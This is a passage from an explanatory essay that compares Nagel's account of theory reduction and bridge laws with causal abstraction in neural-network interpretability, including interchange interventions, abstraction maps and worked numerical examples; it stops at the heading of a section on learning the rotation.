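# Nagelian reduction, bridge laws and causal abstraction in neural networks

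## What theory reduction and causal abstraction each claim

One scientific theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the laws of the other. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave this idea its best-known form in 1961. His main example was the reduction of thermodynamics, the science of heat, to statistical mechanics, which treats a gas as a large number of moving molecules. Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models, one detailed and one simple. Researchers use it to judge whether a short, readable algorithm faithfully describes what happens inside an artificial neural network with far too many parts to read.

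Theory reduction and causal abstraction each depend on a statement that links two descriptions. Suppose researchers study a network that has learned to compare objects, and find a direction in its internal activity that behaves like the variable "these two objects are the same". Their linking statement is that activity along this direction is the sameness variable. In thermodynamics, a similar statement is "temperature is mean kinetic energy". If the two statements play the same role, the algorithm may reduce to the network much as the gas laws reduce to the mechanics of molecules. Otherwise, a successful causal abstraction establishes something weaker than reduction.

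### Nagel's idea

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel held that one theory (the reduced theory) reduces to another (the reducing theory) if and only if the first can be derived from the second, with the help of bridge laws where necessary. A bridge law links a term of the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory. For example, a physicist can show from the mechanics of molecules that the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a thin gas of $N$ molecules satisfy $PV = \frac{2}{3}N\bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. This equation has no term for temperature, so deriving the gas law $PV = NkT$ from it requires the bridge law $\bar{u} = \frac{3}{2}kT$, where $T$ is absolute temperature and $k$ is a constant. Nagel regarded such a derivation as a kind of explanation.

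He also asked whether bridge laws hold by meaning, by convention or as matters of fact, and philosophers still disagree. Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, points out that even the standard temperature postulate, $\bar{u} = \frac{3}{2}kT$, also allows a "reduction" in the opposite direction, and that it is open to criticism from anyone who thinks such postulates must state identities. So a link between a network and an algorithm could fall short of a strict identity and still be comparable to the textbook example of a bridge law.

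In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend Nagel's account of reduction, which many philosophers have thought beyond repair. They argue that the alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that don't refute the account. Their defense makes the account a reasonable standard for judging a new case, though a contested one.

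### Networks, causal models and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a factor called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that bring the outputs closer to the right answers. After training, the weights no longer change, but the activations still vary with each input.

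Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. The task, hierarchical equality, comes from psychology: given two pairs of objects, decide whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both fail to match. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get a yes, (A, B, C, C) a no. In the small network each object is just a 0 or a 1, and the first layer has four neurons with the activations

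$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

If the first two objects match, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero. If they differ, one of the two is 1. Write $d_1$ for $h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2$ for $h_3 + h_4$. The remaining layers then compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2),$$

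where zero means yes and anything above zero means no. (The minus signs follow the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give for a larger network of the same design.)

The obvious algorithm for the task compares the first pair and sets $B_1$ to 1 if its items match and 0 otherwise. It sets $B_2$ the same way for the second pair, then answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

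One can write both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of others. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and output, and its functions are the weighted sums. The network's model is called low-level only because it is the more detailed of the two. The algorithm, which has only a few variables, is the high-level model.

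An intervention overrides one or more of those functions. Holding $B_2$ at 1, for instance, stops the second pair of objects from affecting the answer. The interchange intervention, the kind that matters most for networks, fixes part of a model to the value it would take on a different input. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so $d_1 = 1$, $d_2 = 0$ and $y = 0.01$, which means no. If we run the network on the same input but hold $h_3$ and $h_4$ at 1 and 0, the values they would have on (1, 1, 1, 0), then $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1. The sum inside the brackets is now −1.98, ReLU turns it into zero, and the answer flips to yes. The matching operation on the algorithm sets $B_2$ to 0. Since $B_1$ is already 0, the two are equal, and the algorithm's answer also flips to yes.

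Causal abstraction generalises from this agreement. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level model when matched interventions on the two always lead to matching results. The matching is defined by an abstraction map, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes as a map that "translates the states of a neural network into an algorithms' states". In the small example, the map sets $B_1$ according to whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, and $B_2$ according to whether $h_3$ and $h_4$ are equal. The two models then agree on what happens for each input and on what would happen if someone changed a part.

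Researchers use interventions to test for the second kind of agreement. An easier method is to train a separate classifier to read some property off a network's activations, but this shows only that the information is present, not whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, illustrate the problem with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. So when researchers report that a direction "behaves like" the sameness variable, they ought to mean that replacing the activity along it changes the output as a change in that variable would.

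### From a toy to a trained network

Training seldom produces weights as tidy as those in the hand-made example. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it solved the task perfectly, then tested whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate steps. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. When they matched each of the algorithm's variables with its own group of neurons in the first layer, the best score was 73 per cent.

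Next they applied a translation, an invertible re-description of the low-level variables. They used a rotation, which measures the same activations along new axes that each mix many neurons, and an optimiser searched for the rotation that scored highest. In a first layer of 16 neurons, accuracy reached 100 per cent with eight of the new axes for each equality, and 88 per cent with one. Both figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used for the search. The word "direction" in the opening question is therefore a little loose, because "these two objects are the same" corresponds in this network to a subspace spanned by eight axes, half the dimensions of the layer.

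Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude from the perfect score that the distinction between the network and the algorithm is "one of implementation". That comes close to the language of reduction, in which the reduced thing is nothing over and above what it reduces to. But their second experiment is a reason for caution. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". They again found a subspace with a perfect score, this time for the variable "the first word entails the second". But this subspace split almost without loss (97 to 98 per cent) into one part that encodes the first word and another that encodes the second, so they describe it as a data structure that holds two word identities. The same test failed on the equality network, at 51 per cent, because that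 network's subspace encodes the relation and does not store the objects.

Both linking statements scored perfectly on the interchange test, but only one of them names something the network has already computed at that point. Perfect agreement under intervention is therefore compatible with more than one interpretation of the subspace, and a defender of "temperature is mean kinetic energy" would want to rule out the rival interpretations.

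### A proposed correspondence

Physics has a precedent for asking Nagel's question about maps between models. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) observes that his remarks on the status of bridge laws suit theories conceived as sets of sentences better than theories conceived as families of models. It then asks the same question about "bridge maps", which have exact mathematical definitions. Abstraction maps are similar objects. The table extends the comparison to the other parts of Nagel's account. This broader comparison is a hypothesis that none of the authors named so far has proposed as a whole.

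| Part of a Nagelian reduction | In the gas case | Proposed counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing theory | Statistical mechanics | The network's equations and weights |
| Reduced theory | Thermodynamics | The algorithm |
| Bridge laws | Temperature is mean kinetic energy | The abstraction map |
| Derivation | The gas law follows from mechanics and the bridge law | Network and algorithm agree under matched interventions |
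| Correction of the reduced theory | "Entropy never falls" becomes "entropy almost never falls" | The agreement is only approximate |

The comparison in the table's first row looks weaker than some of the others, because statistical mechanics consists of general laws, whereas a set of weights describes one network. Critics have long complained that Nagel's model requires full-fledged theories on both sides of a reduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology and neuroscience do not supply them. A single network does not meet this requirement any better.

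The fourth row is probably the hardest to defend, because a derivation is a proof, while agreement under intervention is usually established by trials. The gap is narrow for the small network above, which has only sixteen possible inputs, so a patient reader could check every interchange by hand. Nobody can do that for a large language model, and Millière and Buckner describe interpretability work on such models as aiming at approximate abstraction, with a score below 100 per cent. This leaves open whether the missing few per cent resemble the correction of a theory or are simply error.

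The two cases also differ in what people knew beforehand. Physicists had the gas laws, and good evidence for them, long before they had a theory of molecules to derive them from. With networks, we know the lower level first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts, because vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything a network does. But nobody can make sense of those facts in that form. The algorithm starts as a conjecture, and any support for it must come through the map or from the tests.

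### Why the answer matters

That difference in starting point gives the question practical importance. Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* reports an argument by Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann that, after a reduction, evidence confirming the reducing theory also confirms the reduced theory. They use the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, a descendant of Nagel's account in which a corrected version of the reduced theory is derived. If the argument carries over to networks (an inference that neither they nor Tešić draw), the benefit would be large, because researchers can read and alter a network's weights exactly. Claims about the algorithm would then be nearly as certain as claims about the weights, apart from any doubt about the map between them.

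Geiger, Wu and colleagues have something like this in mind when they write that a faithful algorithm can provide guarantees about how a network will behave. A weaker relation would support fewer claims, perhaps only those about inputs and interventions that have been tried. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept fairly permissive terms for saying that a network implements an algorithm, but they hold that not every true claim of this kind explains very much. They imagine a child who passes the equality task with shapes and faces. If she is using the general algorithm, she should also pass when the second pair consists of arrows that point up or down, as long as she can treat the arrows as new values of the old variables. A network might not be able to do this, and its map might then no longer pick out the right activations. A perfect score on shapes and faces doesn't show whether the network can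 handle arrows, but a derivation from the weights that covered arrows too would settle that before anyone ran the test.

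## How bridge laws work in Nagel's model

Deriving a network's behaviour on new inputs would require going from statements about weights to a statement about sameness, a word that appears in none of the network's equations. Ernest Nagel's account of reduction centres on such gaps between the vocabularies of two theories. He published it in 1949, expanded it in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised parts of it in 1970.

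### Shared and separate vocabularies

In some reductions the two theories already use the same terms. Galileo studied bodies falling to Earth, which people of his time treated separately from the motions of the planets. Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation later covered both. The same concepts describe the motion of a planet and of a falling stone, so the derivation needs no bridge laws. Nagel calls such a reduction homogeneous and thinks it raises no special logical puzzle.

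A nonhomogeneous reduction joins theories with different vocabularies. To show why people find such reductions baffling, Nagel imagines someone who knows temperature only as the reading on a mercury thermometer. If told that some substance melts at fifteen thousand degrees, this person might call the statement meaningless, because mercury vaporises a little above 350 °C. The person can resolve this by learning some elementary physics, since temperature changes can also be detected in other ways, such as through a body's electrical resistance. But then the person reads that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, and that a single molecule has no temperature at all. Learning about more instruments won't help with this statement, because it connects temperature with a quantity from a different theory.

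### From moving molecules to the gas law

Nagel sets two formal conditions for a nonhomogeneous reduction, in which the reduced theory uses terms that the reducing theory lacks. Connectability requires assumptions that relate what each missing term stands for to something the reducing theory already describes. Derivability requires that all the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and these assumptions.

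Connectability rests on the logical rule that a term cannot appear in the conclusion of a proof unless it appears in the premises. The rule has trivial exceptions, such as the valid inference from "it is raining" to "it is raining or this gas is hot". But a derivation that brought temperature into the gas law this way would work equally well for the law's denial, so it can't be how physicists derive the law. Nagel uses the rule against Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and the position and momentum of every particle, and could therefore predict the future in every detail. That intelligence could not deduce anything about temperature without a premise that mentions temperature. Similarly, someone who knew every weight and activation of a network could not deduce anything about the algorithm's variables without a premise that mentions them, though Nagel does not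 discuss such a case.

Nagel's example is a box of gas with volume $V$. He assumes that the box contains a great many molecules, that they are perfectly elastic spheres of equal mass and negligible size, and that they obey Newton's laws and exert forces only on impact. He also makes the statistical assumption that if we divide the possible positions and velocities into small cells, a molecule is equally likely to be in any of them. It follows that a molecule is equally likely to be moving in any direction.

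Nagel leaves out the calculation, but a textbook version is short. Let the box be a cube with side $L$. A molecule of mass $m$ that moves towards one wall at speed $v_x$ bounces back, which transfers momentum $2mv_x$ to the wall, and it returns after a time $2L/v_x$. The average force is therefore $mv_x^2/L$, and dividing by the wall's area $L^2$ gives a pressure of $mv_x^2/V$. For $N$ molecules the pressure $P$ satisfies $PV = Nm\overline{v_x^2}$, where the bar marks an average. Since no direction is special, $\overline{v_x^2}$ is a third of $\overline{v^2}$, and so

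$$PV = \tfrac{1}{3}Nm\overline{v^2} = \tfrac{2}{3}E,$$

where $E$ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule times the number of molecules.

Experimenters had found that $PV = kT$, where $k$ is now a constant for a given amount of gas (the earlier $Nk$). The left-hand sides agree, which suggests the postulate

$$\tfrac{2}{3}E = kT.$$

This is the bridge law between temperature and kinetic energy, written for the whole gas. Substituting it into the mechanical equation gives the gas law.

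The example is simplified. Nagel calls it a small fragment of an argument that would fill a treatise. Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, notes that critics have found it imprecise, but keeps it because it shows clearly what a bridge law does. The postulate also covers only ideal gases, whereas thermodynamics assigns temperatures to other substances too, such as milk and mercury.

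### Meaning, convention or fact

Nagel considers whether the postulate holds by meaning, convention or fact, and rejects the appeal to meaning. People who say that the milk is at 10 °C are generally not talking about molecules, and many know nothing about the molecules in it. Standard expositions of the kinetic theory also don't include attempts to prove the postulate by analysing words.

There is a stronger case for treating the postulate that links temperature to mean kinetic energy as a convention. Physicists can test the kinetic theory only if some of its terms are connected with something measurable, and they cannot measure the mean kinetic energy of gas molecules directly. If a thermometer is their only way to measure that energy, they cannot check the postulate independently and have just decided to use temperature as the measure. Those who regard the postulate as a factual hypothesis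 reply that physicists can calculate the energy from other data, such as measurements of viscosity or heat flow, and then check whether it is proportional to temperature.

Nagel thinks the postulate linking temperature to molecular energy can be either a convention or a factual claim, depending on how someone formulates the theory. It works as a convention if temperature provides the theory's only link to experiment, but it is a hypothesis that can fail if viscosity and heat flow provide other links. In *Nagelian Reduction Beyond the Nagel-Model*, van Riel (2011) finds the word "convention" misleading, because deciding that temperature corresponds to molecular energy doesn't make it so. He takes Nagel to mean a tentative assumption that nobody can yet test independently.

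Nagel calls it "double talk" to say that the derivation needs no postulate because physicists have redefined "temperature" as mean molecular energy. If the word has a new meaning, the sentence derived from mechanics looks like the gas law but has different content. To derive the law that experimenters established, one must still assume that the state a thermometer registers is the state the new definition picks out, and no definition can guarantee that. His reply seems to apply to networks too. Researchers can label a subspace "the sameness variable", but a proof about the subspace would establish nothing about the algorithm's variable until they had shown that the two correspond.

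By 1970 Nagel had moved away from treating bridge laws as conventions. Van Riel reports that Nagel denied they are arbitrary stipulations and described them as empirical hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that a bridge law states either that its two terms name the same property or that a law of nature connects the sets of things to which they apply (a "nomic" connection).

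### Why a true biconditional is not enough

Logicians usually write a bridge law as a biconditional, "$x$ is $F$ if and only if $x$ is $G$", which is true whenever $F$ and $G$ happen to apply to the same things. Suppose that, by coincidence, every gas sample above 300 kelvin sat in a green flask and no cooler sample did. The biconditional "a sample is above 300 kelvin if and only if it is in a green flask" would then be true, and someone could use it to deduce a generalisation about hot gases from one about flasks. The deduction would be valid, but the colour of the glass would explain nothing about heat. Van Riel concludes that a sentence's logical form cannot make it a bridge law.

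Requiring a nomic, or lawlike, connection rules out coincidental correlations. Suppose every hot sample happened to be in a green flask. A hot sample moved to a clear flask would have stayed hot, so no law of nature ties temperature to green glass. Interventions on a neural network serve a similar purpose, because they help to separate a variable the network uses from one that is only correlated with it.

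Whether a nomic connection is enough depends on what one wants from a reduction. Fodor (1974, *Special Sciences*) points out that a law could connect two distinct properties. Mental and physical properties might always occur together by law even if no mental event were a physical event, and a dualist could accept that. Showing that heat is nothing over and above molecular motion therefore requires an identity between them.

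Van Riel thinks Nagel already held the identity view in 1961, and cites a passage on how a reduction treats seemingly different traits as "really identical". The passage is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Nagel writes that the reducing science "appears to maintain" the identity, and he is discussing what people find mystifying about reductions. Later in the chapter he says that a physical and physiological explanation of headaches would state the conditions under which they occur, as a matter of contingent fact, and would not show them to be illusory. Sarkar (2015), in *Nagel on reduction*, reads Nagel as a pluralist who allowed both conditionals and biconditionals, with any of the three kinds of justification. The 1961 chapter fits Sarkar's reading better, except that Nagel does reject the appeal to meaning in the gas case. Klein (2009), in *Reduction without reductionism*, also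 defends the permissive version and thinks philosophers were wrong to abandon it as too liberal.

### Significant reductions and formal exercises

Nagel adds non-logical conditions to the requirement of derivability, because without them anyone could reduce a theory by choosing premises that entail its laws.

One condition is that the premises have evidence of their own. Chemists had quantitative evidence for molecules before anyone reduced thermodynamics, and Newton's axioms had support from many fields. Nagel thinks physicists would have been unimpressed if the kinetic theory had yielded the gas law and nothing else. The theory would then have been "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered", because the postulate about temperature would have rested on the same evidence as the law it helped to derive.

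Nagel also expects a reduction to unify laws. In thermodynamics, the gas law and the law that entropy never falls in a closed system are separate assumptions, but both follow from statistical mechanics. The constant $k$ is a subtler example. It depends on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas, which physicists can calculate from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a fluid (Brownian motion) or from the structure of crystals. The results agree closely, so evidence for one law counts indirectly in favour of the others. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann later make a similar argument about confirmation.

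Finally, the reducing theory should add to the reduced theory or correct it. The gas law is accurate only for gases far above the temperature at which they turn liquid. If we drop the assumptions that molecules have negligible size and exert no forces except on impact, the kinetic theory yields van der Waals' law instead:

$$\left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = kT.$$

Here $b$ accounts for the molecules' volume and $a$ for their attraction to one another. The equation describes real gases better than the old law, and setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives back that law. Only the special assumptions about gas molecules have changed, not Newton's axioms, so Nagel still counts the result as part of the reduction to mechanics.

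True premises cannot entail a false law, so a reduction seemingly cannot both deduce a law and correct it. The difficulty is mild in this case because the more realistic premises entail the better law, and the old law follows only from the idealised premises. Kenneth Schaffner later built a revised model of reduction around corrected laws.

These conditions concern evidence and usefulness, so whether one science reduces to another can change over time. Thermodynamics reduces to mechanics once mechanics includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but it did not reduce to the mechanics of 1700. A successful reduction may still have little practical use. Nagel suggests that even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, biologists of his day would have done better to study heredity with the theory of genes.

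### Three formal worries

Critics have drawn some odd consequences from Nagel's definition. Every theory reduces to itself, because any statement follows from itself. Every theory also reduces to any inconsistent theory, because everything follows from a contradiction. Two theories could also reduce to each other, although people expect reduction to run in one direction. The gas equations give a small example of the sort of reversal Kuipers pointed out, since $PV = kT$ and the postulate $\tfrac{2}{3}E = kT$ together entail $PV = \tfrac{2}{3}E$.

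Van Riel replies that these problems affect only an "official" model, which combines Nagel's definition with later writers' interpretations of it. Nagel's surrounding discussion provides ways to block the problems. An inconsistent theory fails the condition that premises be well established. A theory doesn't reduce to itself if bridge laws must be essential to the derivation.

His answer to the inconsistent theory is convincing. His answer to self-reduction works only for nonhomogeneous cases, since Galileo's laws reduce to Newton's without any bridge laws. Van Riel also finds in Nagel the condition that the reducing theory be better established than the reduced one. This would rule out both self-reduction and reversal, because no theory is better established than itself and two theories can't each be better established than the other. But Nagel asks only for evidence with "some degree of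 probative force", and the gas laws had stronger evidence than the kinetic theory did in its early days.

Nagel's remark that reduction is a kind of explanation is a more promising source of direction. But he modelled explanation as deduction from laws, which makes the reduction reversible again. Van Riel argues that the examples suggest a better account of explanation. "There was an earthquake" explains "some windows shattered" only because the earthquake shattered the windows. In the same way, a reducing theory explains what the reduced theory is about, and explains the theory itself only derivatively. On this view the gas case does have a direction, because the impacts of molecules produce the pressure on the walls, while an equation about temperature does not produce the impacts.

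This wider reading is also relevant to the objection that a single network is not a general theory. Nagel asked for explicitly stated theories because without them one can hardly decide "with assurance" whether a reduction has taken place, but he called this requirement an ideal. In 1970 he allowed that physics and chemistry already explained some processes in living things, although nobody could see how to reduce biology as a whole. Van Riel infers that models and fragments of theories can also take part in reductions, though with less certainty about whether a reduction has taken place. If he is right, one network's equations could serve as the reducing side, and they would be far more explicit than most of biology.

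### Kinds with many physical forms

Fodor argues mainly against the claim that every science reduces to physics. He assumes that a reduction needs lawful biconditionals between natural kinds, the classes that figure in a science's laws. Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thinks it very unlikely that such a list appears in any law of physics. He expects the same of psychology if machines can share a psychology with living things. He concedes that many philosophers hold a weaker version of reductionism, and Jaworski (2002) notes that Nagel never required more than conditionals. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann hold, in a passage that Lorenzetti quotes, that a deduction needs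 only that the higher-level term applies whenever the lower-level one does. Nagel warns in a footnote that this is not always enough. Given that every dollar payment is a monetary exchange, we might use physics to work out how exchanges in dollars turn out. To derive a law about all monetary exchanges, we would also need to know that our list of their physical forms was complete.

None of these writers discusses neural networks, but an abstraction map has the same one-way form, because it can map many network states to one algorithm state. If the map covers every state the network can reach, the list for that network is complete, however long it is. A second network that runs the same algorithm with different weights will generally need its own map, much as a bridge statement for dollar bills doesn't cover cheques.

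## How an abstraction map is built and tested

Researchers have to build an abstraction map for each network. They decide which activity in the network corresponds to which variable of the algorithm, how to read off the variable's value, and which operations on the network count as changing it. Any of these choices can be wrong, so researchers test them with interventions.

### Two maps and one equation

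A state of a causal model assigns a value to each variable. $\mathrm{Run}(L)$ is the state that a low-level model $L$ reaches when it runs normally, and $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ is the state it reaches under an intervention $i$. Giving the model an input also counts as an intervention, since it fixes the input variables.

An exact transformation links $L$ to a high-level model $H$ through two maps. One of them, $\tau$, takes states of $L$ to states of $H$. The other, $\omega$, takes interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. They have to satisfy

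$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in the domain of $\omega$. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and convert the final state into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we convert the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If both routes always end in the same state, then, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, the two models agree on hypothetical statements about what would happen as well as on factual ones.

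Both maps must be surjective, so every state and intervention that the algorithm allows has at least one counterpart in the network. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order, meaning that if one network intervention fixes everything that another fixes, its counterpart in the algorithm must fix everything that the other's counterpart fixes.

The maps may be partial, however, leaving some network states with no counterpart. In the small network described earlier, no input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal to 1. If someone forced both to 1 while the second pair matched, the rule "$B_1$ is 1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal" would make the algorithm answer yes, but the network would answer no. The abstraction holds only if the map leaves such states out.

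Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017, for models that include probabilities. They required only that some suitable $\omega$ exist for a given $\tau$. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern gave examples of exact transformations that fail a stricter condition, constructive abstraction, which comes closer to the everyday idea of leaving out detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues drop the probabilities, because a trained network is deterministic, and allow a wider range of interventions. They also make $\omega$ part of the claim, a change they consider inessential, but which makes the link easier to compare with bridge laws because it makes explicit which operations the link covers.

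### Grouping variables

A constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable $X$ its own group of low-level variables, $\Pi_X$, with no overlap between groups. A partial, surjective map $\pi_X$ turns the values of the group into a value of $X$. Low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group that none of these maps use. The maps $\pi_X$ together determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, and $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if the pair $(\tau, \omega)$ is an exact transformation.

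Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such grouping amounts to dropping some variables, merging others and then merging values. They illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers using three hidden neurons:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3).$$

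First they drop $y_3$, so that $z$ depends directly on the inputs: $z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. Then they merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable $Y$. Finally they merge the values of $Y$ into two: 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 0 otherwise. The resulting algorithm compares the numbers and outputs the larger one.

The algorithm agrees with the network on every input and is presented as a constructive abstraction, but the last step fails under an interchange intervention. If the network receives 1 and 4 while $y_1$ and $y_2$ are fixed at 3 and 0, their values on the inputs 5 and 2, it outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 4$. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets $Y$ to 1, meaning that the first number is larger, so the algorithm outputs the first number, 1.

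The mismatch arises because the neurons encode how much larger one number is, and the output depends on that amount. Merging values is safe only if nothing later in the computation depends on the differences between them. The same paper takes a case that meets this condition from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, since scarlet would have had the same effect. All the shades of red can therefore be merged into a single value without losing anything.

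Nobody knows in advance what a pattern of activations in a hidden layer stands for, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues fill in the maps by a rule. The researcher chooses the groups and says what the inputs mean, then runs both models on each input and takes the group's activations to stand for the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, the rule fails and the grouping gives no abstraction.

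Unless the rule fails, it defines a map by stipulation, and researchers then use interventions to test whether the map fits the network's causal structure. This resembles Nagel's view that the temperature postulate can be either a convention or a hypothesis. The parallel is imperfect because viscosity measurements give physicists a second way to determine molecular energy, whereas an intervention tests the consequences of the original assignment.

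### Distributed coding and translation

Assigning each variable its own group of neurons seldom works for trained networks, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons and to make each neuron carry part of several pieces. Smolensky and others described such distributed codes in the 1980s. If all 16 neurons in a layer carry some information about both equalities, they can't be divided into two groups that each carry information about only one equality.

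A translation, such as the rotation of the equality network's first layer, can solve this problem by supplying new variables to group. Because a translation is invertible, a network and its translation describe the same causal system at the same level of detail, whereas a constructive abstraction usually discards detail.

Interventions on the new variables can look complicated in terms of the old ones. Changing the value along only one rotated axis changes many neurons at once, by amounts that depend on their previous activations, which is different from fixing the neurons to constants. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow any operation that turns a model's functions into new functions, then pick out sets of operations that behave like ordinary interventions. Within such a set, two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation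 on the same variable must override the first.

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps in their definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so the equation for $\tau$ and $\omega$ still holds for the combined map.

Their definition is relative to a class of permitted translations, and they show why the choice of class matters with a circuit that solves the equality task using two internal variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $D_2$ records the final answer, and the output copies $D_2$. No single variable records whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. An invertible re-description of the circuit therefore contains a variable for the second pair,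 and the usual algorithm is then an abstraction of the circuit. Setting the algorithm's variable $B_1$ to 0 would require holding $D_1$ at 0 and rewriting the function for $D_2$ so that $D_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair differs. This comes close to building a different circuit, and they doubt that it should count as evidence about the original.

Most researchers permit only linear translations, such as rotations, which may be too narrow for some networks. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a vector encoded the symbol while its size encoded the position. When two positions hold the same symbol, both values lie along one line, and no rotation can separate them. But Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model.

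### An interchange intervention, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example in which the wrong choice of variables hides a perfect abstraction. The network computes "and": it should answer true only if both inputs are 1. Two hidden neurons receive the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and the network answers true if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero.

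| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The algorithm copies the first input into a variable $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, and answers true if both are true. Suppose $V_1$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$. An interchange intervention needs a base input, on which we run the model, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value. In this example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1).

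In the algorithm, $V_1$ is true on the source. We run the algorithm on the base, where $V_2$ is true, and set $V_1$ to true. The output changes from false to true. In the network, $h_1$ is 0.60 on the source. We run the network on the base, where $h_2$ is 0.94, and set $h_1$ to 0.60. The sum is 1.54, which is still below 1.8, so the network outputs false. Because the two outputs differ, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under this map.

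We now rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before exchanging coordinates. The base vector (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0, 1), and the source vector (0.60, 1.28) becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). We rotate this forward again to (0.60, 1.28) and run the rest of the network. The result is 0.08, so the network's answer is true, which matches the algorithm's.

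Interchange intervention accuracy is the average result over many such trials. If there are $n$ possible inputs and each trial uses one source, the full score is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the network and the algorithm give the same output for base } b \text{ and source } s\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. When the source is always the same as the base, nothing changes during the exchange, and the score is just the ordinary accuracy of the network measured against the algorithm.

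Four inputs give sixteen pairs. $V_1$ and $h_1$ agree on fifteen of them, or 94 per cent, and fail only on the pair described above. The rotated variables agree on all sixteen. The algorithm's answer is false in twelve of the sixteen trials, so a network that always answered false would score 75 per cent. Accuracy figures such as the 94 per cent here therefore need to be compared with the score that a useless map would get on the same trials.

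### Learning the rotation

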